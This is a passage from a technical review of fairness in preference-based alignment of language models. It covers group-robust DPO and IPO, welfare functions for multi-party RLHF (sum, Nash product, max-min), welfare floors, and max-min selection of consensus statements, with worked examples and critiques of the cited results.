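They prove that the ordinary formula for the best policy, with $x_g$ in place of $x$, solves this problem too. Each group's prompts are separate inputs, so a fully flexible policy can do the best thing for one group without affecting any other. Proposition 2 follows: deriving the loss from the robust policy problem leads to the same GR-DPO loss as deriving it from the ordinary one. (The ordinary policy is not always the only solution, since a group above the minimum could do somewhat worse without changing the lowest value.)

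So the adversary isn't needed with unlimited capacity and data. Groups compete only because they share the model's parameters and training uses a limited number of comparisons and steps. Group DRO also doesn't need its adversary when a network fits every training example.

The conflict is much greater when everyone must get the same answer. In the earlier example, the majority supplies 80% of the comparisons and prefers a detailed answer 90% of the time, while the minority prefers it 10% of the time.

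| Policy | Loss, majority | Loss, minority |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Ordinary DPO, no group names | 0.406 | 1.242 |
| Smallest worst-group loss, no group names | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Ordinary DPO or GR-DPO, with group names | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Without names, ordinary DPO predicts the minority's choices much worse than the reference model does. Any change that helps one group hurts the other, so the max-min rule keeps the reference model's behavior on this question. With names, both groups reach their lowest possible loss under either objective.

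Naming the groups therefore avoids the choice MaxMin-RLHF has to make, but the system must know which group a user belongs to. A user who disagrees with most of their group still gets an answer fitted to the group's majority, and the worst-group loss doesn't count this as a disparity between groups.

### A squared-loss version

When annotators judge each pair only once, the data make every preference look certain. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, however strong the penalty. Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids this by aiming for a fixed gap between the two responses:

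$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\pi - \frac{1}{2c}\right)^2\right]$$

Ramesh and colleagues call the version that minimizes the largest such loss GR-IPO. If only the last layer is trained, a weighted regression gives the best parameters for fixed group weights without any gradient steps. The zero point is again equal across groups, because every loss at the reference model is $1/(4c^2)$. Divided groups remain a problem because their loss cannot fall as far. With $c = 0.01$, the loss starts at 2,500 and can fall to 900 for a group that splits 90 to 10, but only to 2,400 for one that splits 60 to 40.

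### Two synthetic groups

The first experiments simulated choices among eight actions, with 20 runs of 300 comparisons each. Two groups valued the actions' features differently. In some tests, one group supplied only 20% of the data. In others, one group compared each action with the most distant alternative and the other compared it with the closest, which made the second group's preferences harder to learn. A third set combined both differences.

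Ramesh and colleagues compared their methods with ordinary DPO and IPO, and with versions that weight each comparison inversely to its group's size. GR-DPO and GR-IPO had the lowest worst-group losses in the main tests. Size weighting did almost as well when the groups differed only in size, but had no effect when they differed only in difficulty. The improvements were modest. When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, the worst group's squared loss started at 25 and, in the charts, ended at roughly 18 to 20 under all three versions of IPO.

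A lower loss did not always lead to better decisions. In additional tests where the groups shared the same features but differed in difficulty, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO, but the actions it selected had rewards further below the best available. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The choice of measure may also contribute, because pairs of similar actions are the hardest to predict, yet choosing wrongly between them loses little reward. GR-DPO did best on reward in these tests.

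### Survey answers from five countries

The second experiment used Gemma-2B, a small public language model from Google, and GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 survey questions on topics such as politics, religion and technology. The data came from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country and listed the possible answers. Developers could use such a model to report what a population thinks, which is a different task from answering a Nigerian or Japanese user's own questions.

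Ramesh and colleagues first trained the model to give each country's most popular answer, and used the result as the reference model. They then compared IPO with GR-IPO over five runs. With $c = 0.01$, every country's loss started at 2,500. In their charts, the highest country loss ended at roughly 2,000 or less under both methods, and was lower under GR-IPO. GR-IPO's losses were also more even across countries. For the worst country, both methods ordered roughly 70% to 75% of answer pairs correctly, with GR-IPO scoring higher.

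Groups 2 and 5 gained weight during training and the other three lost it, but no group dominated, since none reached a weight of one half. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, Groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. In that case, scarce data would not explain Japan's high loss, because Japan had the most questions. Even before preference training, the model favored the popular answers of Groups 2 and 5 less reliably, which Ramesh and colleagues take as a sign that these groups are harder for the underlying model.

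This test made domination easier to avoid, because the training pairs did not reflect disagreement within countries. In every pair, the country's most popular answer was preferred to another answer picked at random. A question on which 95% of respondents agreed therefore produced the same kind of comparison as one on which 55% agreed, although the stated aim was to match each country's distribution of answers. The test sets were also small. They held a tenth of the data, or about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan, so a difference of a few percentage points for one country is weak evidence.

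### Limiting the adversary

The max-min objective can lower average performance, so Ramesh and colleagues also offer an objective that adds $\chi$ times the largest group loss to $1-\chi$ times a weighted average of all the group losses. This mixture resembles the easier-to-compute substitute for leximin. The developer chooses $\chi$ between 0 and 1 and the average's fixed weights $\mu_g$, so each group's weight in training is at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. With five groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.5$, every group gets between 10% and 60% of the weight. In the ideal case with group names, any $\chi$ below 1 brings the 90-to-10 group to its lowest possible loss, even though the 60-to-40 group's lowest possible loss is higher. In the synthetic experiments, raising $\chi$ lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average loss.

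Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ for each application to later work. They also state that their method has no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it requires known groups.

In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) let the adversary choose any preferences within a certain distance of the estimated ones. Their method looks for a policy whose responses would beat those of any rival policy even under the least favorable of these preferences, and it does not assume that a reward explains people's choices. In one test, three simulated groups of annotators preferred detailed, concise or balanced writing. For each of 8,000 film-review prompts, the policy had to make a single choice among eight continuations for all three groups.

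The test mixtures of the groups lay within a given KL divergence, or radius, of equal shares. A radius of 0.05 lets one group's share rise from 33% to about 49%, and a radius of 0.5 to about 82%. The radius would have to reach $\log 3$, about 1.10, to include a population made up entirely of one group, as the strict max-min rule does.

The policy trained with a radius of 0.01 beat a non-robust policy under 98.6% of the mixtures sampled within radius 0.05, and under 84.4% of those within radius 0.5. Training with a radius of 0.15 lowered the first figure to 93.4%. A win here means any preference of at least 50%, and the mixtures were drawn at random, so these figures don't measure how the worst-off group fared.

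### Biases that all groups share

Reweighting groups can do little about a preference that all of them hold. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested this by signing chatbot responses with first names that signaled a gender and a race. They simulated three groups of 20 annotators each. All three groups favored names coded as women's. Two groups also favored names coded as Black, while the third leaned against them. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model signed with each kind of name after training. The third row gives the results for their own version of DPO with group DRO.

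| Training | Woman-coded name | Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| DPO with group DRO | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| BA-DPO | 49.2% | 55.5% |

Group DRO reversed 18% of the shift on race, where the groups disagreed, but only 4% of the shift on gender. In a test with 227 real annotators, each treated as a group, it did not reduce the extra length that ordinary DPO added to responses.

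Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) requires the developer to name the attribute in advance. It then adds a bias term to the predicted choice whenever only one of the two responses has that attribute:

$$P_k(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(c\,h_\pi + b_k\,\Delta\big)$$

Here $b_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias, and $\Delta$ is 1 if only the chosen response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. The bias term can account for the annotators' preference for certain names, so training pushes the policy less toward learning that preference. The table uses a simpler version that fits one bias for all annotators.

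Ferrara and colleagues prove that, if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine how biased each annotator is relative to the others, but not the level of bias they share. Raising every $b_k$ by the same amount, while making the policy favor the attribute correspondingly less, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether responses with the attribute are better or everyone is biased towards them. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was under the reference model, but a developer can set a different target. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that the data cannot settle. GR-DPO relies on a similar decision when it measures each group's gain relative to the reference model, since the comparisons do not show that this model treated the groups fairly.

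## Multi-party RLHF: choosing among welfare functions

MaxMin-RLHF and GR-DPO both build in the max-min rule. Other methods learn a separate reward for each party, which can be a person or a group, and let the developer choose the welfare function. This function combines the parties' rewards into a single number for the policy to maximize.

### Sum, product and minimum

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare three welfare functions. Let $r_m$ be party $m$'s reward under a policy for a given prompt, and $r_m^{\min}$ the reward of the response that party likes least. The utilitarian function is the sum of the rewards, and the Nash function is a product of gains:

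$$W_{\text{util}} = \sum_m r_m, \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_m \big(r_m - r_m^{\min}\big)$$

The third function is leximin, which compares the same gains $r_m - r_m^{\min}$ from the lowest upwards. The Nash function comes from John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. It lies between the other two because one party's small gain lowers the product, but a large enough gain for another party can offset this.

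Subtracting each party's worst reward removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. The utilitarian sum doesn't need this step because these constants don't change its choice. For Nash and leximin, the disagreement point gives every party its own least favorite response. A breakdown of talks usually couldn't produce this outcome, because the parties tend to dislike different responses.

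Suppose a developer has three candidate policies for two groups, with the following gains. Bold marks each rule's choice.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The next table shows the choice again after two changes to group 2's numbers. The last column assumes the developer doesn't correct the zero point.

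| Rule | Original | Group 2 times 3 | Group 2 plus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | A |
| Product | B | B | A |
| Minimum | C | B | B |

Tripling group 2's rewards triples every product, so the Nash choice stays the same. Maximizing the sum now selects group 2's best policy instead of its worst, because group 2's gains count for more. Maximizing the minimum selects group 2's second-best policy instead of its best, because group 2 now looks better off. Inflating a group's reward scale therefore helps that group under the sum and hurts it under max-min, at least when zero is the bottom of each group's range.

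Zhong and colleagues' zero point makes the last column irrelevant, but that zero point depends on which responses are possible. Suppose the model could also write a response that group 2 rates 10 points below its previous worst. Nobody would choose it, yet it would raise group 2's measured gains to 11, 13 and 14. Maximizing either the minimum or the product would then switch the choice to policy A, which group 2 likes least. A language model can produce endless terrible responses, and a reward model's scores for them are probably its least reliable. Zhong and colleagues mention the reference policy as an alternative zero point, which would avoid this problem.

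### What the axioms settle

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, start from six conditions that a ranking of reward combinations should meet:

- Raising one person's reward without lowering anyone else's is an improvement (monotonicity).
- It doesn't matter which person gets which reward (symmetry).
- Small changes in rewards don't cause abrupt changes in the ranking (continuity).
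- A person who gets the same reward from both options has no influence on which ranks higher (independence of unconcerned agents).
- Moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the two become more equal, is not a change for the worse (the Pigou–Dalton principle).
- Adding the same number to everyone's reward doesn't change the ranking (translation independence).

They derive a family of rules with one parameter, $\alpha$:

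$$W_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

The rule is the average at $\alpha = 0$. It approaches the minimum as $\alpha \to -\infty$ and the maximum as $\alpha \to +\infty$. In the example, it selects policy A at $\alpha = -0.05$, B at $-0.2$ and C at $-0.5$.

The Nash product does not belong to this family. It appears when scale independence replaces translation independence, so that multiplying everyone's reward by the same positive number must leave the ranking unchanged. Zhong and colleagues use this condition, which leads to sums of powers:

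$$V_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{N\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^\alpha$$

Here $\alpha = 1$ gives the average, the Nash product replaces the formula at $\alpha = 0$, and the limit as $\alpha \to -\infty$ is again the minimum. Q-fair federated learning similarly raises losses to a power. Powers and products make sense only for positive rewards, so using this family requires first choosing a zero point for the rewards.

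The choice between translation and scale independence therefore determines which comparisons between people matter. Translation independence makes the rule depend on differences between rewards, measured in a fixed unit, while scale independence makes it depend on ratios, measured from a fixed zero. The rules assume that one person's point is worth as much as another's, which neither condition establishes, and symmetry makes the result depend on that assumption.

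Stronger versions of the two conditions would remove the assumption, but each leaves only one rule. Only the sum keeps the same ranking when a different constant is added to each person's reward, and only the Nash product keeps it when each person's reward is multiplied by a different factor. As printed, Park and colleagues' translation condition allows a different constant for each person, which would rule out every member of their family of rules except the average. The other members satisfy the condition only if the constant is the same for everyone.

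The Pigou–Dalton principle also excludes part of the published family. With $\alpha$ above zero, the rule rewards inequality, and in the limit it depends only on the best-off person. Max-min is a limit of rules that meet all six conditions, but it fails monotonicity. Leximin satisfies monotonicity but is not continuous.

The axioms don't settle whether to combine people's rewards before or after averaging over the policy's responses. Park and colleagues combine them for each response and then average, whereas MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's rewards first and then takes the minimum across groups. Suppose three responses give two people rewards of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). Maximizing the minimum reward for each response selects the third every time, while maximizing the minimum expected reward selects a coin toss between the first two, which gives each person 2 on average but always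 leaves one of them with 0.

### How much data the rewards need

Zhong and colleagues bound how far the welfare of a policy learned from a fixed set of comparisons can fall below the best possible, and they prove a lower bound on this gap that holds for any method. They conclude that learning for several parties takes more data than learning one reward for all. They also prove that the learned policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that with enough comparisons, no other policy can improve on it by more than a small margin.

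Part of the extra cost comes from the differences between people. As in SharedRep-RLHF, both papers assume that people's rewards draw on the same features, which limits this cost without removing it. In Park and colleagues' version, each of $N$ people supplies $n$ comparisons and has $k$ personal parameters. If $S$ measures the complexity of the shared features and all the personal parameters together, their bound on the shortfall has roughly the form

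$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{k\,S}{N n} + \frac{k + \log N}{n}}$$

The first term covers the parameters that everyone's data help to estimate. The second covers each person's own parameters, so recruiting more people does not reduce it. Even so, with 1,000 original features, 10 shared ones and 100 people, a linear model has 11,000 parameters to estimate instead of 100,000.

This argument works for the average, but the published proof has a gap for every other value of $\alpha$. The proof bounds the error in the combined reward by the error in people's reward differences times a constant, which the paper assumes is finite. But the pairs of rewards (1, 0) and (2, 1) have the same difference, while $e^1 - e^0$ is 1.72 and $e^2 - e^1$ is 4.67. The error in differences can therefore be zero when the error in the combined reward is not, so no finite constant works. The cause is again the undetermined zero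 point, since comparisons reveal only reward differences and every rule in the family except the average also needs levels. Zhong and colleagues' gains are themselves differences, so their method does not depend on that constant, but it needs data about bad responses to locate each party's worst response.

### A small gain for one, a large loss for many

Utilitarians object that max-min can impose large losses on everyone else for the sake of a tiny gain to the worst-off. Suppose one policy gives one group a reward of 1 and 99 other groups 10 each, while a second policy gives the first group 1.1 and the others 2 each. Max-min selects the second policy, and would still do so if there were a million other groups.

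Real trade-offs are milder, but the losses can still far outnumber the gains. If the agnostic model's changes in accuracy in Mohri and colleagues' census experiment held across the training data, the model would make about 8 more correct predictions for people with doctorates and about 640 fewer for everyone else.

The utilitarian side also has a positive argument. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies weighted sums with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If society's preferences over risky options obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank those options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

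An egalitarian can reject the first premise. Under the sum in the example of three responses, a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) is no better than giving one person everything. Many people would say that the toss is fairer because both get a chance. The theorem also does not specify how much weight a developer should give each annotator.

The more basic egalitarian reply is that nobody receives the summed welfare, so gains spread over 99 groups do not compensate the group that stays at the bottom. In the census case, those who lost accuracy remained better served than those who gained it. Rawls accepted that his principle could demand extreme sacrifices in the abstract, but said it was not meant for such artificial choices. That defense is weaker in machine learning, where noisy data can create such choices, as in the coin-flip client example.

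With the families of rules, the dispute becomes one about how much extra weight to give the worst-off. Under Park and colleagues' rule with $\alpha = -1$, a small gain for someone who is 3 points worse off counts about 20 times as much as the same gain for the better-off person. At this setting, the rule still rejects the second policy in the 100-group example; it accepts that policy only when $\alpha$ is below about −5.5. The objection is therefore strong against giving the worst-off absolute priority, especially since a difference of 0.1 may be an error in a reward model, but weak against giving them extra weight.

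Absolute priority also rewards annotators who misreport their preferences. In an example by Park and colleagues, annotators report how likely each of two responses should be, and the rule takes the lowest figure reported for each response, then rescales the two to sum to one. One annotator favors the first response by 60% to 40%, and all the others favor the second by 80% to 20%. Honest reports give the first response a probability of one third. If the lone annotator claims to favor it by 87% to 13%, the result becomes 60% to 40%, which is that annotator's true preference, however many others there are. The proposed remedy charges each annotator for the loss their report causes the others. This makes honesty the best strategy, but it requires a developer or a government that can impose these charges.

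### Improvement for every user

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) avoids weighing one user's gain against another's loss by allowing no losses. The method starts from an existing policy and each user's ranking of sample outputs. It requires the new policy to stochastically dominate the old one for every user, which means that each user's expected reward is at least as high as under the old policy for every reward function that agrees with their ranking.

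Each user's zero point is their position under the initial policy. The method uses only the order of the outputs, so it needs no unit.

Suppose the initial policy gives four outputs a probability of 25% each. One user ranks them a, b, c, d and the other ranks them b, a, d, c. Both prefer a and b to c and d, so the new policy can move all the probability from c and d to a and b. It cannot then move probability from b to a, because that might make the second user worse off. For each user in random order, the algorithm shifts probability to that user's favorite output from outputs that everyone ranks below it. It then trains the policy towards the resulting probabilities.

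If the second user's ranking were d, c, b, a, the exact reverse of the first user's, no shift would be safe and the policy would not change. The guarantee also doesn't determine how to divide any gains. Farajzadeh and colleagues point out that the new policy is at least as good as the old one under any welfare function that never falls when someone gains. But it isn't necessarily the best policy under any particular one, and a user whom the initial policy served badly may stay far behind.

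The experiment used a simulated robot moving across a plane, not a language model. Both users wanted short routes, but only one wanted to avoid certain regions. The table shows the change in each user's reward, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the initial policy.

| Training | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted combination of the true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 |
| Self-play on pairwise preferences | +1.80 | −0.22 |
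| Stochastic dominance | +0.62 | +0.44 |

Only the new method helped both users. Self-play gained the most on an equal mixture of the two rewards, 1.77 against 1.09, so a utilitarian would have chosen it. The policy trained on the true rewards gained only 0.55 on that mixture and collapsed to one kind of route, so it is a poor test of what utilitarian training can achieve.

### Welfare floors in impact space

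Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose framework dates from August 2026, let some people lose but allow the developer to limit how much. They measure a person's welfare from what they would get if the model chose at random between two responses. Suppose the person's utility for the first response exceeds that for the second by $\Delta_z$ on query $z$, and the model picks the first with probability $p_z$. The person's welfare is the average over queries:

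$$U = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\Delta_z\big(p_z - \tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

If utilities are linear in a fixed list of features, then $\Delta_z = a_z^\top \theta_n$, where $a_z$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $\theta_n$ contains person $n$'s preferences. Taking $\theta_n$ out of the average gives

$$U_n = \theta_n^\top \psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[a_z\big(p_z - \tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

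The vector $\psi$ is the model's impact. It is the same for everyone and contains all the information about the model needed to compute each person's welfare. With finitely many queries, the possible impacts form a convex polytope. Maximizing a weighted sum of welfare over this polytope is a linear program, even though welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters.

Developers can then add a floor $b_n$ for each person:

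$$\max_\psi \; \sum_n w_n\, \theta_n^\top \psi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_n^\top \psi \ge b_n \text{ for every } n$$

This is the capped problem from *Minimax Group Fairness* with welfare floors instead of caps on error. People whose floors bind get extra weight, as groups whose caps bind do in that problem. If every floor equals the highest minimum welfare that any model can achieve, the result is a max-min solution, and it is Pareto efficient when all the weights $w_n$ are positive.

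The model can always achieve a floor of zero by choosing at random. If there is only one query and two people disagree about it, choosing at random is the only way to achieve that floor. With several queries, they can trade. Suppose person 1 cares four times as much about the first query as about the second, person 2 has the reverse priorities, and they disagree on both. If each gets their way on the query they care about more, both end up above zero.

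Subtracting the random baseline removes the undetermined constant, but the unit of $\Delta_z$ still depends on how consistently a person chooses. One of the suggested floors avoids this dependence by requiring that no one lose more than a fixed fraction of the highest welfare they could achieve. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction, this limit does not change when someone's utilities are rescaled.

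Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the framework on four datasets, including choices between chatbot responses by 2,387 annotators. Both the utilitarian optimum and ordinary RLHF left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. A few annotators whose floors were binding accounted for the drop. This supports the utilitarian objection, because protecting a small number of people substantially lowered everyone else's welfare. But because so few people account for the drop, a developer can find them and check whether they hold an unusual view or answered carelessly. This check matters because the method treats each person's estimated preferences as correct.

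The framework also includes a rule, random dictatorship, that gives annotators no reason to lie. The model answers each query as a randomly drawn participant would, so exaggerating a preference has no effect. A single trained model can give each person the same welfare as this rule, or closely approximate it. However, the rule ignores how strongly people feel. When a minority cares intensely about something and the majority mildly prefers the opposite, total welfare can fall to an arbitrarily small share of the best possible, though the loss was limited in the four datasets. The results all assume that the developer knows which queries users will ask and that the chosen features capture what people care about.

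### Whose feedback to collect

Welfare functions can also guide decisions before training begins. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can pay for human labels on only some comparisons and uses an AI model to predict the rest from each person's profile. The predictions are less accurate for some people, so the developer must decide whose real answers to buy.

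A person's utility here is the accuracy of their labels: one minus the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, where a purchased label has no error. The method maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\, \frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^\rho}{\rho}$$

with a logarithm in place of the power at $\rho = 0$. This is the power family again, with weights $w_i$ for people the developer wants to favor. As $\rho$ falls towards $-\infty$, the solution becomes the max-min allocation, provided that allocation is unique, and the weights stop mattering.

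The zero point is a fixed level of accuracy for everyone, with no baseline subtracted. Domination is less of a danger than with raw loss, because buying all of a person's labels raises their utility to its maximum of 1. But a purchased label counts as perfect even if the person would answer differently tomorrow. The method could therefore buy many labels from someone who answers at random, even though those labels teach the model nothing.

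The true errors are unknown until the labels are bought, so other AI models estimate them. The algorithm repeatedly buys the label with the largest estimated gain in welfare. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the exact optimum for the estimated objective.

In the experiments, simulated personas supplied the preferences, and the developer could buy 20% of the labels. On the African collection, label accuracy for the worst-served tenth of personas was 77.1% with no purchases, 81.8% with random purchases and 87.5% with the new method. The developer then trained language models on the labels. Across four collections, the version that favored low-utility personas and a designated group achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have produced.

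The 87.5% figure comes from maximizing the plain average ($\rho = 1$), so most of the benefit came from predicting where the AI labels were wrong. Lowering $\rho$ to −5 raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points when all personas had equal weight. This setting is milder than it looks because the paper shifts utilities by $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With the shift, a persona with a utility of 0.77 counts only about 25% more than one with 0.82, whereas it would count nearly 50% more without the shift. The constant therefore changes how egalitarian the rule is, even though it is small and moves everyone's zero point equally.

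## Consensus statements: writing for the least satisfied participant

Developers can also apply the max-min rule after training, when a language model writes a text. Suppose five people disagree about speed limits and a model must write one statement they can all endorse. Each participant is a group of one, and the worst-off group is the person who likes the statement least. Everyone gets the same text, so the developer can't avoid the conflict by giving each group its own answer, which GR-DPO allows.

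### Choosing among sixteen candidates

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used a model with 70 billion parameters to write consensus statements. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The model read a group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each candidate, based on that participant's opinion. A welfare function then combined the participants' predicted scores for a candidate into one number. The function belonged to the power family also used in multi-party RLHF, which runs from the average through the Nash product to the minimum, the Rawlsian case.

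The participants then rated their agreement with the highest-welfare candidate on a scale from 1 to 7. The welfare function affects only the final choice of candidate, so a developer can change it without retraining anything.

When statements were selected using the average as the welfare function, participants, including the least satisfied one, agreed with them more than with statements from the same model without the selection step. When the researchers left some opinions out of the prompt without telling participants, the people who had written those opinions agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did, so the statements depended on what participants had written.

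In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the average, the Nash product and the minimum. None of these functions did best on its own measure, though each should have. The only clear difference was that statements chosen for the highest average did better on minimum agreement than statements chosen for the highest minimum.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximizing the average already helps dissenters, so the functions lead to similar results. This could explain a tie but not a reversal. Noise may have contributed, because the minimum depends on a single prediction, while an average of five predictions has less than half the error if the errors are independent and similar in size. Another possible cause is the zero point of each person's scores. The reward model was trained only on pairs of statements rated by the same person, so, as in MaxMin-RLHF, the data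 don't determine what constant to add to each person's scores. Changing these constants can change which statement has the highest minimum. The researchers assumed "for simplicity" that scores were comparable between participants.

### Rankings instead of scores

The Habermas Machine, presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), avoids this assumption. It keeps the two models but converts each participant's predicted scores into a ranking, then combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs by majority vote. A statement that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of majorities by the weakest majority in each. Near-identical statements don't split the vote.

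Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give two reasons to avoid welfare functions: weighing the strength of one person's preference against another's is questionable, and participants may gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings have no zero point or unit, but they also don't show how badly off anyone is. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, imagine 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, where the insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it.

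The 2024 experiments, which had 5,734 participants in total, produced milder results. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Minorities made up 29% of a discussion group on average, and an analysis of the texts gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. That weight rose to 0.36 after participants criticized the statement and the machine revised it, although the voting rule doesn't guarantee minorities any influence.

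Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core, a guarantee that uses only rankings. A coalition with a share $s$ of the participants can block a statement if its members all rank more than a share $1-s$ of the alternatives above that statement. With five participants and 16 candidates, each person can block the three statements they like least. This is much weaker than max-min protection, since someone could still end up with their fourth-worst statement.

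### Searching for a statement token by token

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, return to the max-min rule and apply it while the model writes. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of a series of choices. Here the state $s$ is the text so far and each choice adds a token $a$. For each participant $i$, a language model prompted with that person's opinion gives the next token a probability $\pi_i(a \mid s)$. The participant's utility for a statement $X$ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and the search looks for

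$$\max_X \min_i \; \sum_{t} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_{t-1})$$

There are far too many possible statements to check them all. A reference model that has read every opinion therefore proposes a few likely tokens at each step, and the developer can search among them in two ways:

- Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial statements, four in the main experiment. It extends each by one token in several ways and keeps the four whose worst-off participant has the highest utility.
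- Finite lookahead tries continuations of up to four tokens with two options for each, adds the first token of the best continuation, and starts again.

Lookahead is meant to reduce hedging. A controversial word may be followed by a qualification that makes the whole sentence acceptable, but a search that scores one token at a time would reject the word before reaching the qualification.

### Egalitarian perplexity

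To compare methods, Blair and Larson compute the perplexity of a finished statement with $L$ tokens under each participant's model and take the highest:

$$\text{PPL}_i(X) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_{t-1})\Big), \qquad \text{EPPL}(X) = \max_i \text{PPL}_i(X)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model gave each token a probability of about one quarter, on a geometric average. Lower egalitarian perplexity (EPPL) is better. Minimizing it is the same as minimizing the largest average loss across individual participants instead of groups.

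The search objective differs slightly because it adds up log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which favors short statements. Twenty tokens at a perplexity of 4 have a total of −27.7, while 40 tokens at a perplexity of 3 have a total of −43.9. The search would choose the first statement, although the second has the lower perplexity. (The description of the experiments mentions partial EPPL as the criterion for beam search, which would avoid this.)

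The main test used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, with four or five opinions each. Best-of-4 samples four complete statements and keeps the one with the lowest EPPL. The prompted Habermas Machine uses the same language model as the other methods, while the original statements came from the older model Tessler and colleagues trained. The table shows average EPPL over three runs.

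| Method | Golden age of democracy? | UK's ties to Europe | Animals for food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best-of-4 | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

Beam search was clearly best, and it also led in a single run with 41 participants. But the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the new statements, stood in for the participants and computed the scores, so the search methods optimized almost exactly what the test measured. Blair and Larson acknowledge that the original machine may have scored badly because a different model wrote its statements.

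Their additional experiments are more informative. Gemma 2 9B wrote statements for five questions, and both Gemma and Llama scored them. GPT-4.1 also ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant. The last column gives the worst rank each method's statement received for any participant, averaged over questions and runs, which is the max-min rule applied to ranks.

| Method | EPPL, Gemma | EPPL, Llama | Worst rank of six |
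|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best-of-10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best-of-5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search beat Best-of-5 when the statements were scored with Gemma but lost to it when they were scored with Llama, so part of beam search's advantage was specific to the model it had searched with. Lookahead had the worst ranks, and Best-of-50 did best in every column. Best-of-50 applies the max-min rule to complete statements, much as Bakker and colleagues did, so these results support using EPPL to choose among complete statements but not to guide a token-by-token search.

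### What perplexity measures

A model's ability to predict a statement is different from a participant's agreement with it. On the first question in the main test, beam search produced a statement that begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", although two of the five participants had answered yes. Beam search still had the lowest EPPL on that question, because most of the words in a fluent sentence are easy to predict whether or not one agrees with it. In a statement of 40 tokens, lowering the probability of the word "not" from 1/2 to 1/20 raises the perplexity by only 6%.

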